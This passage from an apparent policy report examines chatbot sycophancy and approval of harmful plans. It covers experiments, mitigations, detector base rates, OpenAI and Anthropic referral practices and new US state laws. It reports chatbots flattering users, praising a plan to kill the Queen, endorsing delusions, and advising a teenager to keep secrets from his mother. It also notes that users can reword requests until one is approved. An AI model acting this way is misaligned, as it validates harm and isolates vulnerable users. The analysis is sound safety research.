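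Open disapproval can also be a mistake, because the chatbot has usually heard only one side. A man who wants approval for a harsh message to his brother, for example, may have written it because his brother has been hitting him. The chatbot should object when serious harm is likely, and ask questions when it can't tell whether it is.

A chatbot can ask a useful question: how would the absent person describe what happened? Approving replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments tended to leave out that person's view, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that an overlooked point can change people's minds. The support is only moderate, because neither team tested adding the other person's view while keeping the rest of the reply the same. If the absent person is violent, the question could also do harm by persuading a victim to excuse him.

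A chatbot can also turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They took 40 questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements for and against the claim. Some statements were plain, and others began with phrases such as "I believe" or "the user is convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 questions and statements, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

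The models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions but more in response to statements, and they agreed most with users who sounded certain. The researchers then tried several ways of handling the statements. The table gives their estimates on a statistical scale, where a lower number means less sycophancy.

| How the model handled a statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answered it as written | 1.13 |
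| Answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Answered a question that another model had written from it | −0.55 |

This is strong evidence about what models write, but the study did not measure what users do next. The sycophancy was also mild, with a median score of 1 out of 15 across all conditions.

Rewriting a message as a question may help less when people want permission, because they often ask a question already, such as "Am I justified?", which suggests the answer they hope for. The questions in the experiment were impersonal. The closest equivalent for the man would be something like "Should someone send this message to his brother after a quarrel?", but the study did not test that kind of rewriting. Dubois and colleagues also warn that rewriting could subtly change what a user meant, especially on sensitive subjects.

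The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary advises users to ask questions instead of stating beliefs. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users describe similar tactics, such as asking "What am I overlooking?" or wording a question so that the chatbot cannot guess the answer they want. But someone who wants permission has little reason to use these tactics, so developers should not rely on users to do so.

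Training can reduce sycophancy. After Anthropic trained with practice conversations in which users pushed back, sycophancy in relationship advice fell by half. Dubois and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o. Neither comparison isolates the effect of one training method. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers aim for good long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and that regulators consider requiring sycophancy tests before release.

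One way to follow the first recommendation would be to ask users to rate the conversation again a week later. Claude users who seemed to regret acting on its advice gave those conversations below-average ratings, so delayed ratings might help identify replies that people enjoy at first and regret later. Delayed ratings wouldn't identify bad advice when users never realise it was bad, as with those who went on holding false beliefs.

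Two simpler measures, using a cooler tone and labeling replies as written by AI, are unlikely to be enough, because neither weakened the effect of approval in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A label might still help someone who has begun to think of a companion chatbot as human, but the experiments did not test this.

### Long conversations

The measures in the next table are based on findings about repetition, attachment and dissent, not on tests of the measures themselves.

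| Measure | Reason for it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers to reworded requests | Users can keep asking until they get a yes | How often this works on current chatbots |
| Limits on memory | A chatbot can draw on months of confidences to support the user's plan | Whether personal reasons persuade people more than general ones |
| Limits on role-play | Companion characters did worst in Liao and colleagues' suicide tests | Whether the role or the underlying model was responsible |
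| Breaks | Replies to extremist users grew riskier as conversations went on | Whether users calm down or come straight back |
| Handing over to a person | Two people who refused to go on made most of Milgram's participants stop early | Whether users accept the handover |

To test consistency, a developer could word the same harmful plan in ten ways and count a failure if the chatbot approves any of them. A chatbot that approves 5% of versions looks fairly safe by its average score, but if each attempt were independent, a user who tried ten versions would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one approval.

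Limiting a chatbot's memory makes it harder for the chatbot to be consistent. A chatbot that forgets each conversation can't use the man's childhood to justify his anger, but it also can't tell that he has already asked five times, or that last night he asked how to get into his brother's house. Developers could resolve this by letting the chatbot remember earlier warning signs so that it is more careful, while preventing it from bringing up old grievances.

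Role-play creates a similar choice. A chatbot that never breaks character may treat a real plan as part of the story, as Chail's companion seems to have done when he told it he was going to kill the Queen. The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to drop the character and ask whether the plan is real when a user describes an act they might carry out. This would sometimes interrupt people writing harmless violent fiction, but the interruption would be minor.

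A break may work better if the man starts a new conversation afterward. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that chatbots' own earlier messages made them more likely to keep endorsing a delusion. A new conversation removes those messages, unless the product's memory brings them back. If the man returns to the same conversation after an hour, he may be calmer, but it will still contain all the chatbot's earlier approval.

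Handing the user over to a person has the best indirect support, because it brings in someone who may disagree, which a private conversation with a chatbot lacks. The chatbot has to do more than give out another telephone number. ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times, apparently without effect. A chatbot could instead help the user write to a particular friend, or connect him to a crisis line from within the conversation.

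### Why most alerts about violence would be false

If the user will not contact anyone, the company may consider doing it for him. But planned violence is so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 900 million users, or one in a million, are about to attack someone. A detector that catches all 900 but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will also flag about 900,000 harmless users, or 1,000 for each person it correctly flags.

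People can then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they dismiss 99% of the false alarms but also 10% of the true ones. The table shows the result, along with the same detector's results for suicide if one user in 2,000 is planning it.

| Situation | False alarms | True alarms | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, detector alone | 900,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Violence, after human review | 9,000 | 810 | 11 |
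| Suicide, detector alone | 900,000 | 450,000 | 2 |

The same detector is far more useful for suicide because more people are at risk. Human review greatly improves the results for violence, but at five minutes a conversation, reviewers would need about 75,000 hours to read all the alerts.

Whether an alert is worthwhile also depends on what happens next. If p is the chance that a flagged person is dangerous, B the harm that acting on a true alarm prevents and C the harm that acting on a false one causes, then acting does more good than harm when

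p × B > (1 − p) × C

With 1,000 false alarms for each true one, B must be more than 1,000 times C. A more careful reply barely inconveniences a harmless user, so a company can use it freely. A call to a friend may embarrass the user, and a visit from armed police can be dangerous. A company should therefore tell the police only about the clearest cases, after a person has read the conversation. But this also means that some real threats go unreported. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account without telling the police.

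### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI treats suicide and violence differently. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to professional help and that OpenAI does not contact the police about them. When a user seems to be planning to harm someone else, staff review the conversation and may tell the police if they see an imminent threat, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

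When the concern is self-harm, the company may instead alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system in which an adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then usually aims to decide within an hour whether to send the alert. The alert gives the general reason for concern but no part of the conversation.

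This design follows the evidence in several ways. It brings in a person with more influence than a stranger, limits false alarms through human review and gives the user a chance to speak first. But it protects only people who sign up, and someone who has hidden his thoughts from everyone may not. The announcement includes no figures on how many people have enrolled or whether alerts help.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that reviewers check for signs of serious self-harm first, and that parents cannot read the conversations by default. The first outside results are poor. A report found that these safeguards had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and called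 it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

In October 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT failed to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If that rate applied to the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning each week at the time, about 108,000 of them got no referral. OpenAI's 2026 tests showed improvement, but they measured ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to users.

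On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further limits on conversations about violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. If recent conversations show warning signs, it will also be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. This kind of memory helps a chatbot respond consistently. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. Most of these measures limit practical help rather than approval.

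In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or roughly one for every five million of its around one billion weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell from the figure whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few. To judge that, they would need to know how many referrals concerned real threats and how many attackers the system missed. OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

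Anthropic also reports some users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals within six weeks, one of them over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive, and notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for making them. A published threshold could help potential attackers stay below it, but without one, users can't know what they risk by confiding in Claude, and outsiders can't check whether the company treats similar cases alike.

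### Objections

A company whose chatbot is franker may lose some users to a rival, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the approving chatbot. But Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that people like agreement only up to a point.

A chatbot can also be frank without lecturing. Tone made no difference to people's judgements, so a kind objection would probably be as effective as a blunt one. The chatbot might tell the man that anyone would be hurt by what his brother said, but that his message would probably make the quarrel worse.

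A second objection is that a chatbot loses the chance to change someone's mind if it refuses to talk. The best support comes from Chail, who told police he gave himself up after remembering his chatbot's reply that his purpose was to live. Had the app ended the conversation when he first mentioned assassination, he might never have received that reply. But he also wouldn't have received the chatbot's praise for his plan, so his case supports continuing the conversation when the chatbot discourages the plan, but not when it approves. A chatbot can refuse to give practical help and still discuss the decision.

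OpenAI's plan to end some conversations is therefore risky. It makes most sense when a conversation has gone on so long that the chatbot's safeguards may be failing, or when the user keeps pressing for the same help. Even then, the last message should direct the user to a person, because if the conversation just stops, he may take his plan to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

Monitoring could also stop people from confiding in a chatbot at all. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that companies may have to analyse and keep sensitive mental-health information in order to detect suicidal thoughts. The cost depends on how many people fall silent. Suppose that talking to a chatbot keeps a share b of suicidal users safe, and that alerts would save a further share h. If monitoring makes a share d stop confiding, it does more good than harm only when

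(1 − d) × (b + h) > b

If b is 10% and h is 5%, monitoring is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than a third of these users to stop confiding in the chatbot. The true values are unknown, and some people who stop might tell a friend instead. Trusted Contact should deter fewer people than secret monitoring would, because users choose the contact themselves, get a warning before any alert and know that the contact will not see what they wrote.

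Finally, adults have the right to decide for themselves what to do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) promise to maximise users' control over how they use its products, and most requests for approval concern choices that a chatbot should not forbid. Disapproval leaves the decision with the user but still influences them. Teng and colleagues' chatbot changed people's moral judgements in five minutes, so a chatbot that condemned the same choices for a billion users could make their moral views more alike.

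Approval can also interfere with people's judgement. Some Claude users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wished they had trusted their own intuition. For most private choices, a chatbot would respect adults more by asking what matters to them and giving reasons on both sides than by giving a verdict. This argument from autonomy is weaker when the act would hurt someone else, who has not agreed to it, or when the user is in a crisis that may pass.

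### What the law requires

American states have mostly left adults' choices alone and concentrated on children and suicide. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 states had passed by September 2026. All 12 require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which the experiments suggest will do little to weaken the effect of their approval. All 12 also require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, and several extend this to violence against others.

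Oregon requires the company to provide "additional intervention" based on clinical practice if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Colorado and Georgia also require a procedure for users with repeated or severe warning signs. These rules address cases like Adam Raine's, in which repeated referrals are not enough.

California and New York have the most detailed rules on what a chatbot may write. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. California's second law, named after Adam Raine, imposes most of its duties from July 2027, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) provides the full text. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that New York enacted its restrictions in October 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) sets them out. The table compares the two newer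 laws, which protect users under 18.

| Subject | Adam's Law, California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent encouragement | Bans endorsing, promoting or facilitating it |
| Harm to others | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent encouragement of physical or severe emotional harm | Not on the list of banned features |
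| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context | Bans flattery and sycophancy |
| Secrecy | Reasonable measures against discouraging children from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns | Bans encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help |
| Memory | Off by default, with an exception for safety | Bans using personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before |
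| Time | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | No limit |

The rules on secrecy match the evidence well. They would cover ChatGPT's advice to Adam not to confide in his mother. California's time limits would have kept him from spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, if his parents had left the limits unchanged and the company had identified him as a child.

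The laws are less clear about permission. "You'd be within your rights to send that" contains no praise and urges nothing, so California's rules on flattery and encouragement may not cover it. New York's ban on "endorsement" would cover permission for suicide, but its list does not mention violence. New York's ban on sycophancy might fill the gap, though the law does not define the word. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft of Adam's Law defined sycophancy as validating a user's wishes mainly to increase engagement. The final text drops the term.

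Vague terms can make companies too cautious. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed New York's bill, arguing that its subjective definitions would discourage useful AI for young people. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but others share the concern. Governor Gavin Newsom said he vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because it might amount to a total ban for minors, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

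New York's law could also hinder two measures that the evidence supports. It bans outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, so a chatbot may be allowed to say "this would hurt your brother" but not "I don't think you should do this." Its limit on memory, unlike California's, has no exception for safety, so a chatbot might be unable to use what a teenager wrote about suicide the day before.

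Adults get some protection indirectly. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that Californian companies must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. The definition of a companion chatbot probably also includes some general-purpose products. However, a company that checks ages and excludes children avoids nearly all the new duties. Its adult users would still have the suicide protocol that the 2025 law requires.

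California will soon collect data on these measures. Adam's Law requires companies to undergo independent audits, and the state's attorney general will publish a yearly report on them from 2028. From July 2027, the 2025 law requires companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will not show whether the referrals worked. A company whose chatbot referred one person 100 times would report 100 referrals, even if that person never called.
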